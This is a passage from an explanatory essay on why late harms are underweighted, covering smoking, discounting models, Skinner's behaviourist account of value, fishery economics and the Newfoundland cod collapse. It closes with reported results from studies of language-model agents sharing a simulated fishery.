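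Hyperbolic discounting could explain it, since it can make people reverse their plans. Suppose that smoking brings a pleasure worth 4 and, ten days later, a harm of 10. With k = 0.2 per day, an outcome t days away has the weight 1/(1 + 0.2 × t). The smoker then values the two as follows:

| Time before the cigarette | Pleasure | Harm | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 0.80 | 1.43 | Refuse |
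| 5 days | 2.00 | 2.50 | Refuse |
| 1 day | 3.33 | 3.13 | Smoke |
| None | 4.00 | 3.33 | Smoke |

The preference changes about 40 hours before the cigarette. Until then, the smoker sincerely intends to refuse it.

The explanation works less well with realistic delays. If the harm of 10 comes 30 years after the cigarette, the same smoker plans to refuse only cigarettes more than 20 years away. A larger harm would make the smoker change their mind closer to the time of the cigarette, but in this example it would have to be between about 7,300 and 8,800 for them to swear off cigarettes at night and smoke the next day. With a smaller harm they would already have changed their mind by the night before, and with a larger one they would keep to the plan. More immediate harms, such as a cough or the price of a packet, may explain many of these broken resolutions better than cancer does.

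Experiments have not consistently found the predicted reversals either. Story and colleagues describe a study in which people chose healthy snacks more often a week ahead than on the day. But when researchers followed people's choices about real money over several weeks, people switched to the smaller, earlier sum no more often than they switched to the larger, later one. The same people had appeared to discount hyperbolically when they answered a set of questions in one sitting. *Ecological momentary assessment of delay discounting* (2024), a study of very light smokers who were trying to abstain, also concluded that steep discounting may not make such reversals more likely.

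People can change their minds for reasons unrelated to delay. Story and colleagues give the example of women who, a month before giving birth, preferred to avoid an invasive anaesthetic, but often asked for it during labour. They had not foreseen how much relief would be worth to them once they were in pain. A smoker who has just had a cigarette and resolves to quit may likewise fail to foresee how much relief from craving will be worth.

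If smokers discount hyperbolically, deciding about many cigarettes at once should help them smoke less. In the example above, a smoker who chooses one day at a time smokes every day. If a single decision instead covers one cigarette a day for several days, the added pleasures and harms are further away, where the curve is flatter, so the harms lose proportionally less value. Smoking still comes out ahead by 0.10 over five days, but it falls behind by 0.40 over six. Stein and colleagues tested the idea with hypothetical money by having one choice determine one, three or nine gains or losses. Combining the outcomes increased the weight that smokers gave to late ones, more for losses than for gains. The experiment did not test whether this helps anyone smoke less.

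### A habit that continues after the goal changes

Story and colleagues offer an explanation of relapse that combines two ways of choosing and doesn't require hyperbolic discounting. In model-based choice, a person predicts the consequences of an action and judges them. In model-free choice, the person relies on a value stored from past outcomes, without predicting consequences. Model-based choice adapts quickly to new information, while stored values change only gradually, through experience.

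On this account, a person may start smoking after giving too little weight to distant disease. With repetition, the stored value of smoking increasingly controls their behaviour. If they later decide to quit, the prediction changes at once, but the stored value still reflects thousands of enjoyable cigarettes, and seeing a packet activates it.

Consider a smoker who has just learned that she has lung disease. When she thinks about the next cigarette, she expects a pleasure of 4 and a harm that now weighs 5, for a total of −1. Her stored value is still 4, because it came from the pleasure alone. Let ω be the share of control that prediction has, between 0 and 1. The cigarette's overall value is then

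ω × (−1) + (1 − ω) × 4 = 4 − 5ω

and if not smoking is worth 0, she smokes whenever ω is below 0.8. Prediction can have three-quarters of the control and still lose.

Story and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a dieter who is away from the biscuit tin has no preference between eating a biscuit and abstaining. In front of the tin, the stored value makes eating the better option. Both ways of choosing use the same exponential discount rate in this example, so the change of mind comes entirely from what the stored value leaves out. The example assumes that the dieter doesn't expect this change. Someone who did might throw the biscuits away, as some people who are quitting smoking throw away their cigarettes.

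Unlike a formula based only on delay, the account explains why people who have quit drugs often relapse in places where they used to take them. Story and colleagues also cite evidence that smokers who describe their smoking as more automatic are more likely to act against their own goals. Pinquart and Scheurle found that several beliefs about the effects of smoking were less strongly correlated with smoking in older samples, as one might expect if habit gradually replaces expectation. But the correlations were also weaker in samples with more current smokers, so age may not be the reason.

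Habit probably doesn't explain all smoking, since a smoker who walks to a shop at midnight for a packet of cigarettes is carrying out a plan. Story and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still disagree about how much addiction depends on stored values of actions and how much on simpler reactions to cues that have come to predict the drug.

### Learning from other people's deaths

Fatal lung cancer does enormous harm, but it never acts as a punisher that reduces a person's smoking, because the person has no later behaviour for it to change. Smokers learn little more by trial and error from a disease they survive, because people who smoke every day have no smoke-free periods to compare.

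Comparing many people solves this problem. In 1950, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published a study of patients in London hospitals. Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men in hospital for other reasons. The odds of being a smoker were about 14 times as high among the men with lung cancer. No patient could have noticed this from his own life, because he had lived it either as a smoker or as a non-smoker.

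The study relied on patients' memories of how much they had smoked, and people who know they are ill may remember differently. Doll and Hill therefore began their study of British doctors the following year. They asked the doctors about their smoking, then waited to see which of them died and from what causes. Doll had been a smoker and quit because of what he was finding.

He could do that because he used the deaths of strangers to predict his own future. This is model-based learning, which can take account of a disease the learner has never had. But it leaves the stored value of smoking unchanged, so someone can accept the evidence completely and still reach for a cigarette after dinner.

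### Rational addiction and the time-inconsistent smoker

Some economists argue that a well-informed person who keeps smoking may be making no mistake. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy describe a consumer who knows that smoking today will make smoking more desirable tomorrow. The consumer takes the later craving and harm into account, discounts both at a constant rate, and smokes if the whole plan is still worth it. Such a person may regret being addicted, but will not abandon a plan just because time has passed.

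The theory predicts that if the price of cigarettes is going to rise next year, a far-sighted smoker will cut down now, because every cigarette smoked today increases a craving that will be expensive to satisfy later. Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi tested this in *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001), using tax increases that American states had passed but not yet put into effect, and found that smokers did respond in advance.

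Gruber and Kőszegi's own model keeps Becker and Murphy's far-sighted smoker but replaces constant discounting with quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which gives extra weight to the present. This smoker also cuts down before a tax rise, so the test cannot distinguish the two theories, and Gruber and Kőszegi did not conclude that Becker and Murphy were right. Unlike Becker and Murphy's smoker, theirs makes plans to quit and then breaks them.

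Smokers' efforts to quit give better evidence. Consistent smokers already smoke exactly as much as they think best, so they would have no reason to pay for a device that only makes smoking harder unless they expected to break their plan, which a consistent smoker does not. According to *Metacognitive deficits are associated with lower sensitivity to preference reversals* (2022), smokers often deny having a problem with discounting and overestimate how well they could quit. The smoker in Becker and Murphy's model, who foresees the addiction correctly, would not make this error.

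The disagreement affects how high cigarette taxes should be. If smokers are consistent over time, a government has reason to tax them only for the harm to other people. If they are not, the tax can also account for the harm that smokers do to their later selves, against their earlier wishes. Gruber and Kőszegi calculated that this harm to themselves would justify at least an extra dollar of tax per packet.

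### Payments, deposits and taxes

Disease comes too late to discourage the next cigarette, but other people can add an earlier consequence for smoking or abstaining. The most thoroughly tested method is to pay smokers who pass a test showing that they have not smoked. Notley, Gentry and colleagues (2019) combined 31 randomised trials with about 20,000 participants in *Smoking cessation for cancer prevention*. People who could earn payments or other incentives were 1.49 times as likely to have quit at the last check, at least six months after the start (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 1.73). If 7 in 100 people would quit without incentives, about 10 in 100 would quit with them.

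The payments usually stop while the disease they stand in for is still decades away. *Financial incentives for maintaining postpartum smoking abstinence* (2026) reports on women in an English trial who had stopped smoking during pregnancy, three to four years later. Of those who had been able to earn up to £300 over the year after the birth, 16% were still not smoking, compared with 12% of those offered £120 over three months and 7% of those who received only the usual support. The difference between the year-long programme and usual support was statistically significant in the main analysis, but narrowly missed the stricter threshold once the researchers adjusted for more of the differences between the groups. The three-month programme's advantage could have been due to chance.

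Paying people not to smoke doesn't always work. *Vaping cessation interventions* (2026) describes a trial with 320 smokers on low incomes, all of whom received counselling and medication. Those who could also earn money for abstaining were not significantly more likely to have quit after 26 weeks. Patience seems to matter even when the reward is close. Barlow and colleagues describe a four-week school programme that paid teenagers weekly for not smoking, and those who discounted more steeply at the start were less likely to stay off cigarettes. In six of the studies they reviewed, steep discounters did worse in programmes to help people quit, while two found no effect.

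A deposit contract uses a loss instead: the smoker puts up money and gets it back only by quitting. Since smokers discount losses less than gains, one might expect deposits to work better than payments, and they seem to for the few people who agree to them. Scott Halpern and colleagues compared the two in an American trial published in 2015. One set of programmes offered about $800 for quitting. The other required a $150 deposit, which participants who quit got back along with $650. Of the people offered payments, 90% accepted, compared with 14% of those offered deposits. After six months, 15.7% of those offered payments had quit, compared with 10.2% of those offered deposits and 6.0% of those given the usual help. But among people who would have accepted either offer, Halpern and colleagues estimated that deposits raised the quit rate by 13 percentage points more than payments did.

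In a trial in the Philippines by Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010), 11% of smokers accepted a deposit contract that gave their savings to charity if they failed a nicotine test after six months. Being offered the contract made smokers about three percentage points more likely to pass the test. Those who signed risked their own money to restrict themselves, which is hard to reconcile with Becker and Murphy's smoker, whose preferences are consistent over time. The refusals are harder to interpret, because the other 89% may have been content to smoke, overconfident about quitting on their own, or unable to spare the money.

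Cigarette taxes don't require smokers' agreement. Everyone who buys cigarettes legally pays the tax at the shop, before smoking them. In high-income countries, a 10% price increase typically reduces cigarette consumption by about 4%. Smokers who don't cut down pay more and still face the disease.

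## Whether a reinforcer is good if its harm comes late

The American psychologist B. F. Skinner (1904–1990), whose experiments with rats and pigeons shaped the modern study of reinforcement, thought that reinforcement could also explain what people mean by good and bad. In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971), a book for general readers, he wrote, "Good things are positive reinforcers" (extracted in B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2021). He called bad things negative reinforcers, meaning things that people act to escape or avoid.

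Cigarettes seem to be a counterexample to Skinner's definition. They strongly reinforce smoking, and they shorten the average lifelong smoker's life by about ten years. The definition still counts them as good, and it implies that a manufacturer who made them more addictive would improve them.

Skinner knew that a reinforcer can do harm later. In the same book, he describes governments that provide sports, gambling and alcohol to keep people from leaving, and lotteries that raise as much money as a tax without turning voters against the government. Perone (2003), in *Negative Effects of Positive Reinforcement*, adds the examples of eating junk food and watching television instead of exercising. He argues that people do little to resist such harms because nothing unpleasant happens at the time. Skinner's remedy was to create an immediate unpleasant consequence, which Perone finds ironic because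 Skinner was the best-known advocate of positive reinforcement.

### Adding up the consequences

Skinner's best defence is to apply the definition to each consequence separately. The effect of the nicotine is good, the lung cancer is bad, and the cigarette is bad overall because the cancer outweighs the nicotine.

Cancer is aversive in Perone's sense, because patients go through surgery and chemotherapy to get rid of it. It rarely punishes smoking, but an event can be aversive in one setting and not in another. Perone compares two experiments on electric shock. In one, rats responded for food, and some responses also produced a shock. Shocks of 0.3 to 0.4 milliamps almost completely stopped the rats from responding. In the other, rats could prevent shocks by responding, but did so reliably only when the shocks reached about 1 milliamp.

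Adding up the consequences also requires a common scale for pleasure and harm. Perone describes unpublished experiments by Baron, Williams and Posner that suggest one. The researchers kept raising the number of responses that rats had to make for each reinforcer until the rats gave up. The rats worked harder for richer milk and for a longer break from a task in which they had to keep avoiding shocks, so the number of responses could in principle measure the value of relief as well as food. But if the same shock can be aversive in one task and not in another, the total may depend on which task the researcher uses.

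Even if someone solves the problem of measurement, anyone making this defence still has to explain how long to keep counting, what to do about harms that the agent never feels, and how a total that includes the future could guide a learner that responds only to what has already happened to it.

### How long to count

A cigarette comes out as good if we count its effects over a single day, but bad if we count them over forty years. The judgment can also change more than once, as with a business loan that may look good over a month, bad over five years of repayments and good again over twenty years. Nothing in the process of reinforcement determines how long a period to use.

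Even over a whole life, which might seem the natural period, whether a reinforcer is good can depend on whether we add up the value of the years or average it. Suppose that each year of adult life is worth 10 to a person and that smoking adds 1. A smoker who lives from 20 to 70 gets 50 years worth 11 each, or 550. A non-smoker who lives from 20 to 80 gets 60 years worth 10 each, or 600. Smoking is worse by the sum but better by the average per year, because the average leaves out the years that the smoker loses.

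### Harms the agent never feels

The smoker never experiences those lost years. If he dies suddenly of a heart attack, with no earlier illness, everything he experienced from smoking before that day may have been reinforcing. To count his death as a loss, someone has to predict the longer life he would otherwise have had and compare it with the one he did have.

Harm to other people is also left out of the agent's own total reward unless they respond in a way that affects the agent. Hocutt, a philosopher sympathetic to Skinner, bases his account of morality on such responses. He argues that morally good acts are those that reinforce other people for reinforcing those acts. For example, if a neighbour helps you, the help rewards you for thanking him, and your thanks make him more likely to help again. This fails when the people affected cannot respond, as when they do not know who harmed them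 or are not yet born.

Skinner discusses a harm that its victim may never feel. He endorses the saying that it is better to be a conscious slave than a happy one, because he sees the real threat as a system of slavery so well designed that nobody revolts. He calls the eventual consequences for the slave exploitative "and hence aversive". But a slave who remains content until death never tries to escape those consequences. If his life is still bad, it must be bad by some standard other than what reinforces or punishes him.

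For harms that outlast the individual, Skinner proposed a further standard, the survival of the culture. He thought that a culture, like a species, survives by adapting to its environment, and that it does better if it helps its members get what they need and avoid danger. He accepted that this doesn't give everyone a motive. In another extract from the B. F. Skinner Foundation, he tells someone who asks why they should care whether their economic system survives that "there is no good reason why you should be concerned", but adds that a culture is worse off if it hasn't convinced its members otherwise.

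Cigarettes aren't obviously bad if the standard is whether a culture survives. Most of the people they kill have already raised their children and done much of their life's work, and countries where most men smoked have survived. This standard can include harms that come after a person's death, but it can also leave out the harm to the person.

### Local and overall returns

Even a correct total would not influence a learner that could not respond to it. In a passage from *Upon Further Reflection* quoted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, Skinner says that a consequence changes the behaviour in progress when it arrives, so a late one mostly affects whatever the animal has been doing in the meantime. He rejected the claim that animals respond to the overall level of reinforcement by maximising it.

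Richard Herrnstein, a colleague of Skinner's at Harvard, developed a theory of what animals do instead. *Melioration Learning in Two-Person Games* describes the theory, which Herrnstein worked out with William Vaughan and called melioration. A learner compares the local return of each option, meaning the reinforcement it has obtained from that option divided by the time it has spent on it, and shifts towards the option with the higher one. If p is the share of choices that go to option A, then

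dp/dt = f(v_A − v_B)

where v_A and v_B are the local returns and f is an increasing function that equals 0 when they are the same.

This rule can leave the learner worse off overall. Suppose that x is the share of its last 100 choices that went to A, and that A pays 5 − 4x points while B pays 4 − 4x:

| Share of recent choices that were A | A pays | B pays | Average per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
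| 0% | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 50% | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A always pays one point more than B, so a learner that follows local returns moves towards A until it chooses nothing else. It then earns 1 point per choice, but would earn 4 if it always chose B. Each choice of A gains one point immediately but takes 0.04 points off each of the next hundred payoffs, a total loss of 4.

The learner wrongly chooses A because it never connects the falling payoffs with its earlier choices of A. It can make this mistake even when discounting is too weak to favor A. If γ is 0.99 per choice, the later losses still weigh about 2.5 points against the gain of 1, so a learner that attributed those losses to A would choose B.

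In an experiment published in 1981, Vaughan gave pigeons a similar choice, and they followed the local returns even though this got them less food overall. But pigeons do not always ignore the overall return. In *Gambling-like behavior in pigeons*, birds that could choose a risky option earned an average of 91.5 food rewards over five sessions when no signal announced the outcome, and their preferences roughly tracked the expected amount of food. When signals announced the jackpots, the birds came to prefer the risky option and earned only 51.2.

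Melioration also doesn't specify the period over which a learner calculates local returns, as *The active time model of concurrent choice* points out. The paper's simulations try three different periods. If the period were long enough to show how payoffs fall as A becomes a habit, the learner would have the information it needs to choose B, although it would still have to compare different ways of dividing its choices between A and B.

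The psychologist Howard Rachlin based his account of self-control on that comparison. An alcoholic may prefer each drink to refusing it and still prefer a sober life to a drunken one. A single refusal brings little benefit, because the benefit comes from a pattern of refusals lasting months or years. Rachlin held that people show self-control when the consequences of the long pattern control what they do, and he argued that a pattern is easier to keep up once it has begun. He and Eric Siegel tested this in 1995 with pigeons that usually took a small, early food reward over a larger, later one. When the birds had to peck 31 times and only the last peck determined the reward, they chose the larger one much more often. They tended to start on the key for the larger reward and stay there, although they could have switched without penalty.

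Those pigeons had already received both rewards many times, but a lifelong smoker or someone who has drunk heavily since the age of sixteen has no adult years without the habit for comparison.

A learner that relies on past consequences can still learn to wait if it meets the later consequence often enough. *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* simulates a learner that could take an immediate reward or give it up for a better one later. Waiting was rare at first. But each time the learner happened to wait and then collected the better reward, the situation in between gained value, until reaching that situation was enough to reinforce waiting. A repeated harm could discourage an earlier act in the same way.

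### Rules and advice

Skinner's own solution was for people to use what others have learned. Elsewhere in the 1971 book, he considers a child who is handling a knife dangerously. The child could learn from cutting himself or from a milder punishment by his parents. His parents could also show him what knives do and give him a rule, such as never to cut towards himself, so that he can learn without getting hurt. Skinner adds that the rule works only because the child already has a long history of learning to follow instructions.

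He also set rules for himself. In his autobiography he worried that absorbing pastimes were leaving him too tired for important work, and Perone quotes the rules he made: "No more chess. No more bridge problems. No more detective stories." A rule can also come with a penalty. Perone marks late coursework down heavily, and few students hand it in late. He doubts he imposes the penalty more than once in a hundred opportunities.

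Skinner doubted that rules would work as well for the distant future. In a 1982 talk, *Why We Are Not Acting to Save the World*, he said that advice about it may be good, but that its quality has very little to do with whether people will take it. On his theory, people learn to follow advice when doing so brings rewards, and the rewards for following advice about the distant future come too late for them to learn from. In the published version, he wrote that ethics is "mainly a matter of the conflict between immediate and remote consequences" (quoted in B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2020).

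In *War, Peace, and Behavior Analysis*, Skinner (1988) explains why institutions do not solve the problem. A senator who proposed abandoning all nuclear weapons would soon lose his seat, and a carmaker that sold only slow, economical cars would go out of business. Skinner admits his hopes in 1971 were perhaps too optimistic. His alternative is a community like the one in his novel *Walden Two*, where everyone has a good immediate reason to do what the community needs in the long run. In a later essay (excerpted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation from *Recent Issues*), he calls for arrangements under which people would behave "as if the future were acting now", but says he is no longer sure that anyone could design them.

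His pessimism may go too far. *Not evolved to save the planet* points out that people can ride bicycles, though they did not evolve to do that either. Psychologists disagree about how people pursue distant goals. *Theory Integration for Lifestyle Behavior Change in the Digital Age* describes a theory in which people picture a distant outcome and measure their progress towards it, so that closing the gap itself becomes a reinforcer. Someone who wants to be healthy at seventy can then get some satisfaction today from walking 10,000 steps. *On Having a Goal* (Ramnerö and Törneke, 2014) explains goals within the behaviourist framework, as a kind of rule-following. On either account, somebody must have worked out that walking today affects health at seventy.

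### Is health a standard from outside?

In the 1970s several philosophers tested Skinner's definition with the case of a sadist. *Psychological Foundations of Value Theory* (Rottschaefer, 1982) reviews their arguments. If torturing people reinforces a sadist, then by Skinner's definition torture seems to be good for him. Gilbert Fulmer, who used the Roman emperor Caligula as his example, concluded that Skinner could not avoid this result, and George Graham doubted that he could. Hocutt accepted that what is good varies from person to person.

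Rottschaefer replies that they confuse reinforcement with pleasure, and one person's reinforcers with those of the species. On his reading of Skinner, nutritious food is reinforcing because it keeps the body working well and so helps the species survive. Its taste is only a clue to this. He would presumably say that the pleasure of cigarettes is also only a clue to their effect on the body, and a poor one.

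The reply saves the definition by changing what counts as a reinforcer. Skinner defined a reinforcer by its effect on behaviour, so nicotine is one, and so is saccharin, which rats will work for although it gives them no nourishment. If only things that help the body work well count as reinforcers, then the standard for what is good is health, and an observer would need a doctor as well as a record of what people do. Evolution doesn't ensure that what reinforces behaviour is also healthy. Sweetness may reinforce eating because sweet foods nourished our ancestors, but Skinner stressed that selection prepares a species only for a future that resembles its past, and our species evolved without cigarettes.

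Survival has a similar problem. In a 1971 review on chomsky.info, the linguist Noam Chomsky asked what objection Skinner could have to oppressive controls if they ensured the survival of a culture. Rottschaefer answers that Skinner meant much more by survival than staying alive, including medical care, a healthy environment, openness to change and a willingness to experiment. Those are reasonable things to want, but a harsh and closed society may last for centuries without some of them, so survival alone can't justify including them.

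A behaviourist can respond that the standard of health itself comes from reinforcement. People value health because illness hurts and because parents and doctors have praised them for looking after themselves. On this view, people who call smoking bad are repeating what their community has taught them to say. This may well explain why people condemn cigarettes, and it requires no values outside nature. But they are still judging cigarettes by something other than the effect on the smoker's own behaviour, since the community's disapproval may not influence him.

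Hocutt also defends the definition against the philosopher G. E. Moore, who argued that "good" can't mean any natural property, because one can always sensibly ask whether a thing with that property is good. Hocutt replies that this objection would succeed only against a definition of the idea the word conveys. A definition can instead identify the things the word applies to, much as "water" applies to H₂O even for people who have never heard of hydrogen. Cigarettes are a harder case for him than Moore's question, because they concern which things are good. They are reinforcing, but most people, including many smokers, say they are bad.

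The defence based on total consequences can answer that objection, but only by using more than the reinforcement the smoker has already received. If the harm comes within his lifetime, counting consequences over a longer period will include it, but at twenty he has to predict the disease, because it has not happened yet. If the smoke harms somebody else, even a perfect forecast of his own reinforcers and punishers may leave that harm out, and he would need a standard that gives the other person's illness some weight.

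## A fish stock: slow environmental damage and the discount rate

A fish left in the water can breed, so overfishing reduces a fleet's later catches. In 1973 the Canadian mathematician Colin Clark found that a rational owner might deliberately fish a stock to extinction, even if nobody else could fish it and the owner knew exactly how fast it would grow back. *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics* (Munro and Sumaila, 2015) describes how this contradicted a well-known 1962 study by James Crutchfield and Arnold Zellner. They had concluded that a sole owner would never push a stock below the level that gives the largest sustainable catch, however steeply the owner discounted the future.

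### An owner who makes no mistakes

In the simplest version of Clark's model, a stock of x fish grows each year by

F(x) = r·x(1 − x/K)

where r is the growth rate when fish are scarce and K is the largest stock the water can support. Growth is slow when there are few fish to breed and slow again when the water is crowded, and it peaks at K/2. Catching costs nothing, and the owner can catch fish as quickly as they like. A catch t years away has the weight e^(−δt), where δ is the discount rate.

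Suppose the owner is deciding whether to leave one more fish in the water. That costs one fish now. In return, yearly growth rises by F′(x) = r(1 − 2x/K), and the owner can catch that extra growth every year without shrinking the stock. An endless stream of that size is worth F′(x)/δ today, so the fish is worth leaving as long as F′(x) is greater than δ. The best stock is the one at which the two are equal:

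r(1 − 2x/K) = δ, so x = (K/2)(1 − δ/r)

Once δ reaches r, no fish grows fast enough to be worth leaving, and the best stock is zero.

The full calculation gives the same answer. The catch at any moment is F(x) minus the rate at which the stock is growing. Putting this into the discounted sum and integrating by parts turns the total into the starting stock plus the discounted sum of F(x) − δx. The owner should therefore move at once to the stock that makes F(x) − δx largest, and stay there. With r = 0.10 a year and K = 100, the results are:

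| Discount rate δ | Yearly discount factor, e^(−δ) | Best stock | Yearly catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 2.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.951 | 25 | 1.875 |
| 0.10 | 0.905 | 0 | None |

Suppose an owner starts with a full stock of 100 fish and discounts at 0.10. Keeping 50 fish means catching 50 now and 2.5 a year afterwards, which is worth 50 + 25 = 75. Keeping 25 is worth 75 + 18.75 = 93.75, and catching everything is worth 100.

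The discount factors in the table are yearly. A learner that acts once a month with γ = 0.99 has a yearly factor of 0.886 and would empty this stock. If it acted once a year with the same γ, it would keep about 45 fish in the stock.

This owner foresees the collapse perfectly. There is no rival, no gap in the data and no reset before the loss arrives, so of the four reasons a learner can give late harm too little weight, only discounting applies. Better forecasts or more experience would not protect the stock, because the owner has no mistaken beliefs to correct and the damage comes entirely from the objective.

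The owner could reply that selling the fish is a sound investment. If money earns 10% a year, the proceeds from 50 fish earn the value of 5 fish a year, twice what those 50 would have yielded in the water. Munro and Sumaila call this "the ultimate in asset stripping". They say a society might keep more fish than a private owner would, because its discount rate is probably lower and because people value the existence of a species in a way that earns the owner nothing.

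### When scarce fish cost more to catch

Boats usually have to search longer as fish become scarce. Suppose each fish sells for 1 and costs 20/x to catch. With r and K as before, the best stock is 60 with no discounting, about 46 at δ = 0.05 and 37 at δ = 0.10. No discount rate brings it below 20, because at that stock a fish costs as much to catch as it sells for. *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction. Comment on Smith* (Sinn, 1982) argues similarly that, on the standard assumption about harvesting costs, even a very slow-growing species should not go extinct.

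This protection fails if the species needs at least 25 fish to sustain itself, because fishing then remains profitable even after the population is too small to recover. *Open Access and Extinction* (Berck, 1979) makes extinction depend on how the smallest viable population compares with the smallest one worth exploiting. Costs also do little to protect fish that swim in dense schools, since a boat that finds a school can fill its nets even when few schools are left. Munro and Sumaila report a stricter condition from Clark for cases where costs rise somewhat as the stock shrinks but even the last fish is worth catching. In those cases, extinction is the most profitable plan if δ is more than twice r.

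In *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1979) studied owners whose benefit does not rise in proportion to the catch. They found that for such owners, a high interest rate justifies extinction only if the stock is small to begin with. Economists still disagree about how often a high discount rate makes it profitable to deplete a stock. In 2007 Quentin Grafton and colleagues claimed that in real fisheries the most profitable stock is larger than the one that gives the biggest sustainable catch, even at high discount rates. Clark and his colleagues disputed this.

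### When nobody owns the stock

In 1954 the economist H. Scott Gordon described open access, where anyone may fish. New boats keep arriving as long as fishing is profitable, which in the example above continues until the stock falls to 20. A year later Anthony Scott pointed out that a sole owner who cared only about the current season would drive the stock toward the same level. So we can't tell from the number of fish left whether the people fishing were impatient or competing with each other.

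Sharing can do as much damage as steep discounting. In the version with free catching, a sole owner with a δ of only 0.02 keeps 40 fish. If five fleets share the stock, and each expects to get a fifth of the extra growth from any fish it spares, a fleet will leave a fish only if F′(x) is above 5 × 0.02 = 0.10. No stock size meets that condition, so the fleets take everything. Expecting even a fifth is optimistic, because a rival may catch the spared fish before it breeds. If rivals always do, even a fleet that doesn't discount gains nothing by waiting.

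### Newfoundland cod

Catches of northern cod, the stock off Newfoundland and Labrador, peaked at just over 800,000 tonnes in 1968, when trawlers from many countries worked the area. Ten years later the catch was about 140,000 tonnes. Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Cod Moratorium* reports that harvestable cod fell by 82% between 1962 and 1977. Canada took control of the waters out to 200 nautical miles in 1977, and catches recovered to around 250,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s. By 1992, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Cod Moratorium of 1992*, the mass of fish old enough to breed was 1% of its estimated peak. The fisheries minister, John Crosbie, announced a two-year moratorium, which directly affected about 19,000 fishers and plant workers. Apart from small exceptions, it lasted until 2024.

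Open access explains the first decline better than the second. In the 1960s, a crew that caught less left more fish for crews from other countries. After 1977, Canada could set quotas for most of the stock, but the stock still collapsed. Foreign boats did continue to fish the part of the banks beyond the limit.

Errors in estimating the stock contributed to both declines. The international commission that set quotas in the 1970s meant them to be sustainable, but it overestimated how many cod there were and how fast they grew. In 1986 or 1987 an association of Newfoundland's inshore fishers commissioned a report, which suggested that Canada's fisheries department was overestimating the stock by more than 100%. With that error, a quota meant to take a fifth of the fish takes more than two fifths. Estimates that rely on the catch rates of commercial boats are especially risky, because crews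 with good equipment can keep finding fish as the stock shrinks. High catch rates also keep costs down, so the fleet sees little warning in its accounts.

The clearest sign of discounting came after 1989, when an internal review confirmed the inshore fishers' criticism. Scientists recommended halving the quotas, and the government ignored them. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia, officials often raised quotas to meet economic needs. They put this year's jobs ahead of later catches, but unlike Clark's owner, they didn't plan to empty the stock. They also may not have been discounting in the strict sense, because a minister who closes a fishery loses votes now, and a successor gets the credit when the fish return. Skinner describes much the same kind of incentive in his account of environmental inaction.

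Feedback was also slow, because northern cod take about five to seven years to mature and a shortage of young fish reduces the breeding stock only years later. Slow feedback does no harm if the forecasts are right, but these were wrong, and the review corrected them only three years before the closure.

The estimates look like the most important of the four causes after 1977, since officials who had known the true size of the stock could not have presented the same quotas as sustainable. But accurate estimates might not have been enough, since the government refused to halve the quotas. Natural causes may also have contributed. The Independent's *Who Took the Fish from the Goddamn Water?* reports wide agreement that overfishing caused the decline of the 1960s and 1970s, but competing explanations for the decline in the early 1990s. George Rose and Carl Walters argued in 2019 that the fisheries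 department had understated the role of overfishing and overstated that of natural causes such as starvation.

### Language models in a shared fishery

In a simulated fishery, researchers know the true stock and can change one condition at a time. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced one for language models, called GovSim. Five copies of one model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, but if the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses permanently. From a full lake, the group can catch 50 tons a month, or 10 tons each, indefinitely. The models are not trained on the game, so they must work out this sustainable catch from the instructions and what they remember of earlier months.

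Piatti and colleagues also presented the same mathematics as a shared pasture and as a polluted river. They ran each of the three settings five times and counted how often the resource lasted 12 months. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse*", repeated the fishery with three runs per model and added newer models. Both teams also tested a version that gave the agents a warning: if everyone takes more than a stated amount, there will be less next month. The survival rates for some of the models were:

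| Model | Piatti and colleagues, all settings | Curvo and colleagues, fishery | Fishery with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude-3 Opus | 46.7% | – | – |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | – | 100% | 100% |
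| GPT-4o-mini | – | 0% | 100% |

The fishery was the easiest of the three settings, which partly explains the higher figures in the second study. In the original study, the warning lengthened survival by four months on average.

Talking also helped. The four best models overused the resource by 22% more when Piatti and colleagues stopped them from communicating. But the first conversation comes after the first harvest, which was too late for many groups. Curvo and colleagues mixed models to see whether careful agents could restrain careless ones. Groups of four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini survived in all three runs. With a second GPT-4o-mini in place of a DeepSeek-V3, one run in three survived, and with a third, none did. GPT-4o-mini typically agreed to catch less once the others had explained the problem, but by then there could be few fish left in the lake.

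Framing also mattered. When Curvo and colleagues replaced the fishery with a shared house where rubbish piles up unless the residents remove it, most of the models that had emptied the lake kept the house habitable. Another approach is to prompt the models to describe their situation before acting. In an example from *Theory of Scene* (2026), five agents first identify the fish as a shared resource, then each takes 10 tons in the first month without any of them having proposed it.

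*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) describes a similar simulation in which groups of models told to be altruistic sometimes harvested too little and starved. When the resource grew slowly, groups running DeepSeek-R1 lasted significantly longer than those running any other model tested. When simple rule-based agents replaced the language models, stronger punishment generally helped groups last longer at moderate growth rates.

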